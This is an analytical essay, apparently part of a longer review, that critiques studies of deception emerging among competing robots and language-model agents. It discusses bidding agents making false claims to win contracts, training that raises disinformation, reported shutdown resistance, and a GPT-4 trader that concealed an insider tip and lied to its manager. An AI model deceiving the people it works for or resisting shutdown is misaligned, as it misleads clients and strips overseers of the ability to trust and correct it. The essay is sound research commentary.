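All six models won more often and deceived more after revising their strategies. GPT-5's win rate rose from the equivalent of 3 contracts in 50 to 24 in 50. But at least 84% of sessions already contained a falsehood before any revision, so revision spread lying over more of the conversation rather than introducing it.

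### Did lying win the contracts?

The table only weakly supports Ying and colleagues' conclusion that agents learn to win by refining their lies. DeepSeek's share of deceptive turns rose the most, by 20 percentage points, but its win rate rose the least. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, GPT-5 deceived in 86% of turns after revision and won 46% of contracts, slightly fewer than the 48% it won with less deception. An agent that has just read a client's feedback could also improve its pitch in many ways without lying.

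The honesty-guided agents provide a better test, and some of them did extremely well. With honesty guidance, Gemini won every contract, so no deceptive strategy could have done better. Kimi won 90% with deception guidance. This comparison used only three models and 10 of the 50 scenarios. The agents' original instructions also still permitted them to misrepresent themselves, so the honesty-guided agents had conflicting instructions.

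After revising their strategies with honesty guidance, agents deceived in only about 40% of turns, but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral revision. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition it counts falsehoods. The guidance seems to have led agents to tell more lies in fewer turns, so the result doesn't show that either honesty or deception wins.

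Ying and colleagues also argue that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. They tested strategies that agents had developed in one scenario in nine others. Unrevised agents won 11% to 22% of the time. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deception guidance, and Qwen won 67% of the time with honesty guidance. If each scenario counts once, Qwen won nine times with deception guidance and six with honesty guidance, a difference that chance would produce fairly often (*p* is about 0.2). Honesty guidance also transferred well by this measure, since it at least tripled the unrevised win rate.

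The unrevised baseline also has problems. The "before" figures match the paper's results for bidders that made one statement each, whereas revision followed a five-turn session. In the one-statement contests, GPT-5's two bidders together won only 10% of the contracts, although the client was instructed to name one of them as the winner. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened to the other 90%. If a bidder speaks only once, the share of its sessions with a falsehood must also equal the share of its turns with one, but for GPT-5 the two figures are 0.94 and 0.64.

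The multi-turn contests look like a sounder baseline, because their two win rates add up to 1. As the first bidder against Gemini or Grok, an unrevised GPT-5 won 16% to 18% of contracts and deceived in 34% to 38% of its turns. Its win rate after revision is still much higher than this, and deception increases more from this baseline than Ying and colleagues report. So revision probably has some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

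### Is deception evolutionarily stable here?

According to Ying and colleagues, deception emerged as an "evolutionarily stable strategy". John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this term in 1973 for a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once almost everyone uses it. To test whether deception meets this definition, a researcher would add a few honest bidders to a population of deceivers and see whether they did better or worse than the deceivers.

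Ying and colleagues did not test this. Their agents did not form a population or reproduce, and each revised its strategy only once. They set this limit to exclude long-term drift, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a single revision, but it means the results can't show where strategies would settle after repeated revisions.

Even so, deception might well be stable in this arena. Suppose an honest bidder beats a deceptive one 30% of the time (an invented figure) because the client prefers extravagant promises. Deceivers win half of their contests with each other, so when honest bidders are rare, they win less often than deceivers and honesty can't spread.

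Now suppose the client checks claims and rejects each deceptive bidder half the time. A rare honest bidder wins whenever its rival is rejected and 30% of the time otherwise, so it wins 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of its contests. When two deceivers compete, both are sometimes rejected, so each wins only 37.5%. Honest bidders would then spread, so the stability of deception depends on the client. The client in the arena never learned from past contracts, much like the teammates in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment before they resumed training.

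Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their text-only arena may not capture the long-term effects of reputation, that automated auditing may miss subtle manipulation or introduce biases, and that they offer no remedy.

### Training on whatever the audience preferred

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models' weights under competitive pressure. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

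A model wrote two versions of each item. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, each of whom said which version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Neither method directly rewarded falsehood.

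The trained models narrowly beat their untrained versions. After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of sales contests, where 50% would be a tie. Real people also preferred its pitches, in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%).

GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages of each kind for problems. These are the proportions it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
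|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in speeches | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one flagged pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a flagged post, it changed a death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

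El and Zou's summary gives relative increases, which sound far more dramatic than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, but Qwen still produced it less often after training than Llama had before training. Llama's rate fell by 28.9%, even though its posts became more popular. The summary also pairs figures from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from training Llama with the simpler method, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from training it with text feedback.

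El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, but disinformation in speeches didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. They conclude that the strength of the effect depends on the audience and the behaviour measured. This describes their data more fairly than the claim that competition consistently erodes alignment.

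As in the bidding study, the models produced some falsehoods before they competed. But here the starting rates of misrepresentation were only 1% to 2%, which left much more room for them to rise, and the increases were small. The number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13.

### When a language model decides what counts as a lie

Mitri's robots scored points for time spent at the food, which a program could measure exactly. In these two studies, language models judged both which agents won and which ones lied.

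Ying and colleagues compared GPT-4o with two human experts on 50 sessions. The humans chose the same winner in 96% of cases, and agreement on which turns were deceptive was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the rules much as people would. It doesn't show that real clients would follow those rules, because the experts worked from the same transcripts and criteria. A real client might also ask for references or consider past missed deadlines.

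The auditor's measure also differed slightly from the paper's definition of deception, which requires an intention to mislead. The auditor checked statements against a short private profile, so an honest mistake about a delivery date would count as deception.

El and Zou's check for disinformation was even narrower. It flagged any message with a number or quantitative claim missing from the source. That would catch the altered death toll but miss a false accusation with no number, and it would also flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

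Measuring rare behaviours requires an especially accurate judge. El and Zou validated each of their five checks by comparing GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on only 20 examples. For misrepresentation, GPT-4o raised no false alarms on the ten acceptable pitches, but a judge that wrongly flags a tenth of acceptable pitches could easily do the same. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged even 1 in 100, false alarms would be about as numerous as the misrepresentations it reported. If some writing styles trigger more false alarms than others, a change in style could look like a change in honesty.

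An error that affects all messages equally matters less because it cancels out when researchers compare rates before and after training. Human checks would be most useful on a random sample of messages from both stages, reviewed by people who don't know which stage each message came from.

### Populations of inherited prompts

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the kind of selection used in the robot experiments. They point out that agents in the bidding study revised themselves individually rather than being selected from a population.

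The population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. Any agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced by a new agent, whose prompt was an altered copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The model wrote these altered copies without knowing what the market rewarded. The agents did not know about the payments or bankruptcies and had no memory of earlier rounds.

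One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. An agent with the starting average accuracy of 37% lost about 215 per round and soon went bankrupt. Breaking even required 80% accuracy. The other market ignored accuracy but charged agents 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. An agent using the starting average of 309 tokens lost 209 per round, even if all its answers were correct.

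| Condition | Correct answers, round 1 → 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 → 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random removal and copying | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because selection for short answers removed the written working that the model needs to get long multiplications right. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "Silence is mandatory".

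These agents submitted confident answers that were nearly always wrong, but the behaviour doesn't meet the definition of functional deception. It spread because it was cheap, and the market would have paid the same even if everyone had known the answers were worthless. The experiment does show that selection among prompts can produce harmful behaviour that no agent planned and no rule directly rewarded.

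The third row is a control that the other two studies lacked. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even though removal and copying were both random. This increase was not statistically significant across ten runs, but it suggests that a language model asked to rewrite a prompt tends to make it more elaborate, which improves the arithmetic. Without the control, a researcher might have credited selection with the whole rise to 94%.

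In Ying and colleagues' "neutral" revision, the agents knew whether they had won and were trying to do better, so it was not neutral in this sense. A matching control would have agents rewrite their strategies without seeing results. El and Zou could similarly train a model on randomly chosen messages instead of the audience's favourites. These controls would show how much of the increase in deception came from rewriting or retraining alone.

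Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one task, and the two markets differed in both their fines and their charges. The agents also could not communicate. If they had private information and a customer to persuade, researchers could test whether lying spreads by selection.

### Experiments in which cooperation spread

Competition doesn't always favour the agents that behave worst. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Agents never met the same partner again, so a donor could gain only if its generosity led other agents to help it. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process continued for ten generations.

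Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became more cooperative in three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed no reliable improvement, and cooperation among GPT-4o agents declined in all five runs. Small differences at the start seem to have mattered for the Claude populations. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the three runs where cooperation increased, and 44% and 47% in the other two.

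Selection may not explain all of this. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes recognise that a bias in how models rewrite strategies could produce some of the difference, but they had no control to measure it. They also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for selection.

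Donors in this game saw an accurate record of what the recipient had given in the previous round, along with up to two earlier donations in the chain of partners. No agent could falsify its record. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record to a single donation, cooperation among Claude agents increased less. False records would plausibly do more damage, but the experiment didn't test them.

Transparency also limited deception in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Their agents played through short programs they wrote, which could read an opponent's code before choosing a move. Some agents were told to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, some to maximise it by any means, and some to use deception where it helped. The agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not substantially outscore their opponents in either of two games,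 over ten runs. The result does not show how deception emerges, because the researchers assigned it to these agents, but it suggests that deception brings little advantage when receivers can inspect how a decision is made.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that followed either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy written by one of three recent models. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. In larger groups, the selfish attitude came to dominate and everyone ended up with less.

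In one of their games, larger groups give each assistant less reason to contribute. Each contribution of 1 unit doubles, and the whole group shares the proceeds equally, so a contributor gets back 0.5 units in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The assistants were anonymous and knew only how many others had cooperated in each past round, so users couldn't reward a particular assistant for cooperating. The assistants also couldn't lie to each other, so selfishness spread without deception.

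## What the results show about goals, self-preservation and consciousness

Popular Science (2009) described the robots that hid their food as "designed to cooperate" and said they had "learned to lie to each other" to hoard it. Abrams's *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, published earlier in Discover, described heroic robots that "died to save other robots". Reference works have since repeated both claims, sometimes as results of a single experiment.

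If they were true, the robots would seem to have had intentions, loyalties and something to lose. The papers describe much simpler machines.

### What the press added

| Popular claim | Where it appeared | What the papers report |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers designed the robots to cooperate | Popular Science | The first genomes were random, and no robot earned points for helping |
| Researchers programmed the first robots to light up at the food | Popular Science | For three generations, robots were lit about half the time everywhere |
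| Within nine generations, robots were directing each other to the food | Popular Science | Robots were attracted to blue light after generation 9, in an experiment where chance controlled the lamps |
| A third of the robots evolved to look for liars | Popular Science | 32.6% of robots tended to move away from blue light |
| Cheats lit up to pass the poison off as food | Abrams | Competing robots tended to light up far from the food |
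| Robots died at the poison | Abrams | Robots lost points there and carried on with the trial |

"Learned" is misleading too, since no robot's weights changed during its lifetime. Avoiding blue light would also be an odd way to look for liars, because a robot that conceals food keeps its light off near the food. Mitri and colleagues instead attribute the robots' varied responses to weak selection.

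Other accounts were more careful. Zimmer (2007), in *Evolving Robotspeak*, opens with "Loyalty, teamwork, cruel deception" but then explains that the clones had "no code of honor in their silicon heads" and just shared the same instructions. That seems a fair way to use such words. He also writes that competing robots followed the light "even if it meant they had to abandon their food", but the 2007 paper doesn't report this, and its attraction test never gave a robot a choice between light and food.

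### Heroes at the poison

Abrams quotes Floreano's description of the natural situation that the arena imitates: "if you eat poison, you die". In the arena, a robot that spent two seconds on the black paper lost 40 points out of a possible 1,200 and kept driving.

The "heroes" were presumably the clones that evolved to light up at the poison. A robot couldn't distinguish poison from food until it was on the paper, so it was already losing points by the time it could warn others. Lighting the lamp didn't lower its score any further. A robot would sacrifice points only if it stayed on the poison longer than it otherwise would, to keep the warning visible.

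Selection could favour self-sacrifice among clones. If a robot lost 40 points by staying on the poison for two extra seconds, and that saved a colony-mate three seconds there, the colony would be 20 points better off. Floreano and colleagues report that robots in these populations were lit for most of their time on the poison, but that doesn't show how long they stayed. To show a sacrifice, researchers would have to compare how long the same robots stay on the poison with and without colony-mates in view, which the paper doesn't do.

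### The score, the function and the goal

People who say that the robots "wanted" to hoard food may mean any of three things.

The first is the score, which the experimenters kept. Robots did not receive it as an input, so they had no information about how well they were doing.

A trait's function is the effect it had in past generations that explains why it persists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. If Mitri and colleagues are right about why lamp use fell, the function of keeping the lamp dark at the food is to avoid attracting rivals. The behavior can have this function even if nothing inside the robot represents it.

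A represented goal is a state inside an agent that stands for an outcome and guides the agent towards it, by a different route if the usual one fails. For example, a thirsty person whose tap is broken tries a neighbour's. Suppose researchers jammed a robot's lamp so that it stayed lit while the robot was at the food, attracting rivals. A robot with the goal of feeding undisturbed might first try to block its rivals or lead them away. An evolved robot can't revise its weights, so it would feed as before with its rivals around it.

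A behavior can serve a function for individual robots without raising the population's score. Hiding food had a function for each robot, but populations with working lamps scored lower than those without. Anyone who inferred the robots' "goal" from the experimenters' score would have expected populations with working lamps to score higher.

### The case for goals anyway

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that this standard is too strict. He proposed that we take the "intentional stance" towards a system, which means we assume it is rational, attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them. In his view, if those predictions are consistently right, the system has those beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. People already do this when they say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

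If a robot wants food to itself and believes that light attracts rivals, it should keep its light off at the food. This prediction is right for most of the robots, which never lit up there, and wrong for the minority that usually did. A researcher can predict the light correctly in both cases by adding up the robot's weighted inputs. Treating a chess program as having beliefs and desires is useful because nobody can follow its calculations by hand, but these robots' calculations are simple enough for anyone to follow.

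Different combinations of beliefs and desires can also explain the same behaviour. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A robot that keeps its lamp off could want to be alone and think light attracts company. It could equally want company and think light drives others away, which would also explain why many of the robots drive towards blue light. To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs other behaviour for which their predictions differ, and a robot that can only steer and switch a lamp shows little behaviour of that kind.

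Another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, bases content on function instead of prediction. On her account, a sign represents whatever had to be true for past responses to it to succeed in the way that made those responses survive. When clones evolved to light up at the food and approach blue light, the approach succeeded because food was there. Even if the robots have no beliefs, their light therefore represents food and is false when a robot lights up somewhere else by mistake.

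Her account fits the competing robots less well, because it requires the sender and receiver of a sign to have evolved to cooperate, and these robots evolved as rivals. Even for the clones, her account gives the light a meaning without implying that any robot has a goal in mind.

The robot's controller leaves little room for a plan to mislead a rival. It has no hidden layer to combine inputs before they reach the tracks and lamp, so the lamp can't, for instance, be lit when exactly one of two sensors is on and dark when both or neither are. The robot has no model of other robots, only the brightness of blue light in each quarter of its view. The controller carries forward only a fading trace of food or poison from one moment to the next, and less than 1% of that trace is left after five seconds, so it has nowhere to store such a plan.

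A hidden layer or a longer memory wouldn't by itself show that a more complicated robot had a goal, so the jammed-lamp test would still be worth running on it. Allen (1995) takes a similar view, arguing that philosophical theories of such mental states should be starting points for experiments and that we shouldn't decide in advance which kinds of thing can have them.

### What would count as self-preservation

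Selection in these experiments could not produce robots that tried to stay in existence, because every trial ran its full length whatever a robot did, and after the last trial the program replaced the whole population, including the parents. The parents' genomes usually didn't survive intact either, since at the mutation and recombination rates in the 2009 paper, only about 6% of offspring would be exact copies of a parent.

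In other studies, agents could die. The simulated animals of de Bourcier and Wheeler died when they ran out of energy. In Avida, predators ate prey, and self-preservation was a function of looking poisonous because it helped some prey stay alive. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced language-model agents that went bankrupt. The surviving prompts had features that kept agents solvent, although the agents had no information that bankruptcy existed.

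To show that an agent has its own continuation as a goal, an experiment would have to let the agent affect whether it continues and give it some information about the threat. It would also have to separate continuing from scoring. For example, a plate on the arena floor might switch off any robot that touches it. A robot that would otherwise have spent the last 40 seconds of a trial on the food would lose 800 points, so selection would favour avoiding the plate. If the program credited the robot with those points anyway, avoiding the plate would no longer protect its score, and a population that evolved under this rule shouldn't come to avoid the plate.

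A robot that avoids the plate may only be avoiding its colour. A better test would be to take robots that had evolved to avoid one threat and present them with a different one, such as a door that closes on their charger. If they also avoided the new threat, that would suggest that they represented what the threats had in common.

Researchers have had the same difficulty with language models. In 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some models had interfered with a script meant to shut them down partway through a series of maths problems. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explicitly told the models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models complied. This suggests that the interference came more from confusion about instructions, or persistence at the task, than from a wish to survive. Palisade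 has since reported that several models resisted shutdown despite clear instructions, so the explanation is still disputed.

### Four levels of deception

Much animal deception requires no grasp of what others believe. In 1986, Robert Mitchell divided it into four levels, which Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, sets out with the rule that an animal follows at each. The artificial examples below are additions to his list:

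| Level | Rule | Animal example | Artificial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always look or act this way | A butterfly whose wingtips resemble its predators' heads | Harmless prey in Avida that look poisonous |
| 2 | Do this whenever the other animal does that | An anglerfish that moves its lure when prey is near | A robot whose lamp responds to other robots' lights |
| 3 | Do whatever has worked before | A dog that limps because limping has got it petted | Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent during training |
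| 4 | Plan an act that will give the other a false belief | Humans, with other apes in dispute | Language-model agents, also in dispute |

A robot that turns off its light whenever it touches the food, no matter which robots are nearby, is closer to the first level than the second, because it responds to the food and not to the robots that miss the food as a result.

A dark robot may not deceive at all by Mitchell's definition, which Šekrst (2022) quotes in *Everybody Lies*. The definition requires that the receiver register something from the sender and respond to it appropriately because of what it means, that the meaning be false, and that the sender benefit. A dark robot gives its rivals nothing to register. The levels apply more naturally to robots that light their lamps on the open floor, if those lamps did mislead.

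Šekrst finds the lower levels of deception in plants and bacteria as well as animals. Some orchids resemble female bees or wasps, and males pollinate them while trying to mate with them. Some bacteria manipulate their hosts by making proteins that imitate those of the host's cells. An orchid has no brain, so misleading behaviour alone can't be evidence that the deceiver understands anyone's beliefs.

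The hard boundary is between the third and fourth levels. Emil Menzel studied a chimpanzee called Belle. Whenever she uncovered hidden food, the dominant chimpanzee, Rock, raced over and took it all, so she became slower to approach the food while he was around. Mitchell treats her dealings with Rock as fourth-level deception. The robots achieved much the same result by not emitting light, so Belle must rank three levels above them because she adjusted her behaviour to what Rock was doing, in ways that are hard to explain unless she had planned it.

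Courtland explains why it is difficult to establish that an animal intends to deceive. If researchers see a deceptive act only once or twice, they have an anecdote. If every member of the species does it in the same way, it is probably an inherited routine. If only some individuals do it often, they may have learned that it works.

Dennett gives the example of a dog that wanted her master's chair. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She may have wanted him to believe that she needed to go out, or she may only have expected him to get up, which requires no idea of his beliefs. In *Thoughts about Thoughts*, Jonathan Bennett separates these possibilities by asking whether the animal acted with some result in mind, and whether that result was just a change in the other's behaviour or a change that it meant to bring about through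 the other's mind.

Even chimpanzees haven't clearly passed this test. According to The Open University's *Studies on animals' understanding of false belief*, experiments in which chimpanzees compete for food suggest that the animals understand something of what others see and know, but haven't shown that they understand false beliefs. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues found more favourable evidence in 2016, when they tracked apes' eyes and saw them look in anticipation towards where a person mistakenly believed an object to be. Researchers still argue over whether the apes were representing a belief or following a simpler rule about where people look for things. For the robots, the answer to Bennett's first question is already no.

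### Why hiding says nothing about experience

Whether an agent is conscious is a separate question from whether it represents other agents' beliefs. An agent might represent those beliefs without having any experiences, and a newborn baby may well feel pain without representing anyone's beliefs.

One way to assess whether a system might be conscious is to examine its internal workings. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness. These include feedback loops in perception, a limited workspace that makes selected information available to the rest of the system, a way to monitor how reliable the system's perceptions are, and a model of its own attention. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers reject. They concluded that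 none of the AI systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

Mitri's robots have almost none of these properties. The trace of food is a kind of memory, but it isn't feedback within perception. The robots have bodies, at least when researchers load their genomes into real machines, but the relevant indicator requires a system to model how its own actions change what it senses. Another indicator is learning from feedback in pursuit of a goal. No single robot did this, though the population did something like it over 500 generations.

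Hiding food doesn't make a robot more likely to be conscious. Changing a single weight can turn a robot that advertises food into one that conceals it, and nobody would suppose that this change made the robot conscious, so if the robot that conceals food is conscious, the one that advertises it is too. Some philosophers have independent reasons for thinking that very simple systems have experiences, and the finding that the deception is mindless doesn't undermine those reasons.

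Researchers who study animals rely more on behaviour. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that crabs in a less preferred kind of shell were more likely to leave. The crabs seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell, which is hard to explain as a reflex. But a weighted sum can also produce a trade-off, and the robots' steering already balances red light against blue. The crabs' behaviour is better evidence of feeling because their nervous systems share a long evolutionary history with those of animals that we have other reasons to think can feel.

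Behaviour is even harder to interpret in language models. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a gaming problem in their essay *What Has Feelings?* (2023). A model trained on human writing can reproduce the things people say and do when they have feelings, whether or not it has any, so those behaviours lose most of their value as evidence. The robots weren't trained on human writing and can't have picked up human habits in this way. But keeping a lamp dark near food was not considered a sign of feeling in the first place.

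### Agents that write down a plan to deceive

Unlike robots and orchids, language models can state an intention in advance. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform. It received an insider tip and had been told that management disapproved of trading on such tips. In many runs it traded on the tip anyway, wrote in private notes that it should keep the tip from its manager, and then reported that it had acted on market trends, although nobody had told it to deceive.

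The notes refer to what another party will come to know. Mitchell's fourth level requires such a reference, which was missing from the robots, the mimics and the dog. So the conclusion about intention in robots doesn't automatically apply to these agents.

But a written plan isn't necessarily what produced the behaviour. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible explanations that rarely mentioned the pattern. A written plan to deceive could likewise be a plausible explanation for a lie that had another cause.

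Researchers can test this by editing the notes before the model writes its report. If the model reports honestly once they delete the line about keeping the tip secret, the plan helped cause the false report. They can also change what the manager knows. A model that still blames market trends after being told that the manager has already seen the tip isn't lying to keep the manager ignorant.

The model may well have arrived at the plan by continuing a familiar kind of story about a crooked trader. That doesn't settle much about whether it intended to deceive, because a person who copies a swindle from a film still intends to swindle. It is a stronger objection to claims about feelings, because a model could produce the same words without feeling anything. Testing a plan in this way also doesn't show how the tendency to deceive arose, since the agents that rewrote their strategies in the Bidding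 Arena were already making false claims before they competed.

### Deception with and without intention

Definitions of AI deception differ on whether they require intention. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) requires it, but defines it so that researchers can test for it from an agent's behavior. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have served it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed. It deceives if it intentionally causes another agent to believe something false that it doesn't believe itself. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true.

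The earlier game with two patches and scarce food shows how this works. If the receiver trusts the lamp, a sender that lights the empty patch scores 0, while one that stays dark scores −0.2 on average because the receiver then finds the food half the time. If the receiver were certain to go to the empty patch whatever the sender did, staying dark would also score 0, and the sender would have no reason to light the lamp. So the sender's purpose in lighting it was to send the receiver to the wrong place.

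Whether an evolved robot passes depends on what is supposed to be choosing. The robot isn't choosing, since its lamp would come on just the same under the guarantee. Selection would respond over the generations, because false lights would stop helping the robots that show them. But a breeding program has no beliefs about where the food is, and only the robot has that information.

Park and colleagues (2024), in a survey of AI deception for the journal Patterns, drop the requirement. They count the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" as deception if the system is pursuing some outcome other than the truth, and they leave open whether it literally has beliefs or goals. This is close to functional deception. The two definitions can classify the same text differently. If competition for readers trains a model to invent figures regularly, Park and colleagues would call that deception, while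 Ward and colleagues would also need evidence that the model invented the figures in order to mislead readers.

Park and colleagues' definition also does not cover plain concealment. The robots kept their rivals from learning where the food was, mostly without giving them false beliefs, even if a robot's tendency to steer one way counts as a belief.

The broader definition is more useful to a client who hires the wrong contractor, since a false promise does the same damage whatever its cause. Intention matters more for predicting what the system will do next. An agent that promises an impossible delivery date because the promise wins contracts will probably stop once clients start checking dates, or switch to a claim they can't check. An agent that gets dates wrong out of habit will keep doing so whether or not clients check.
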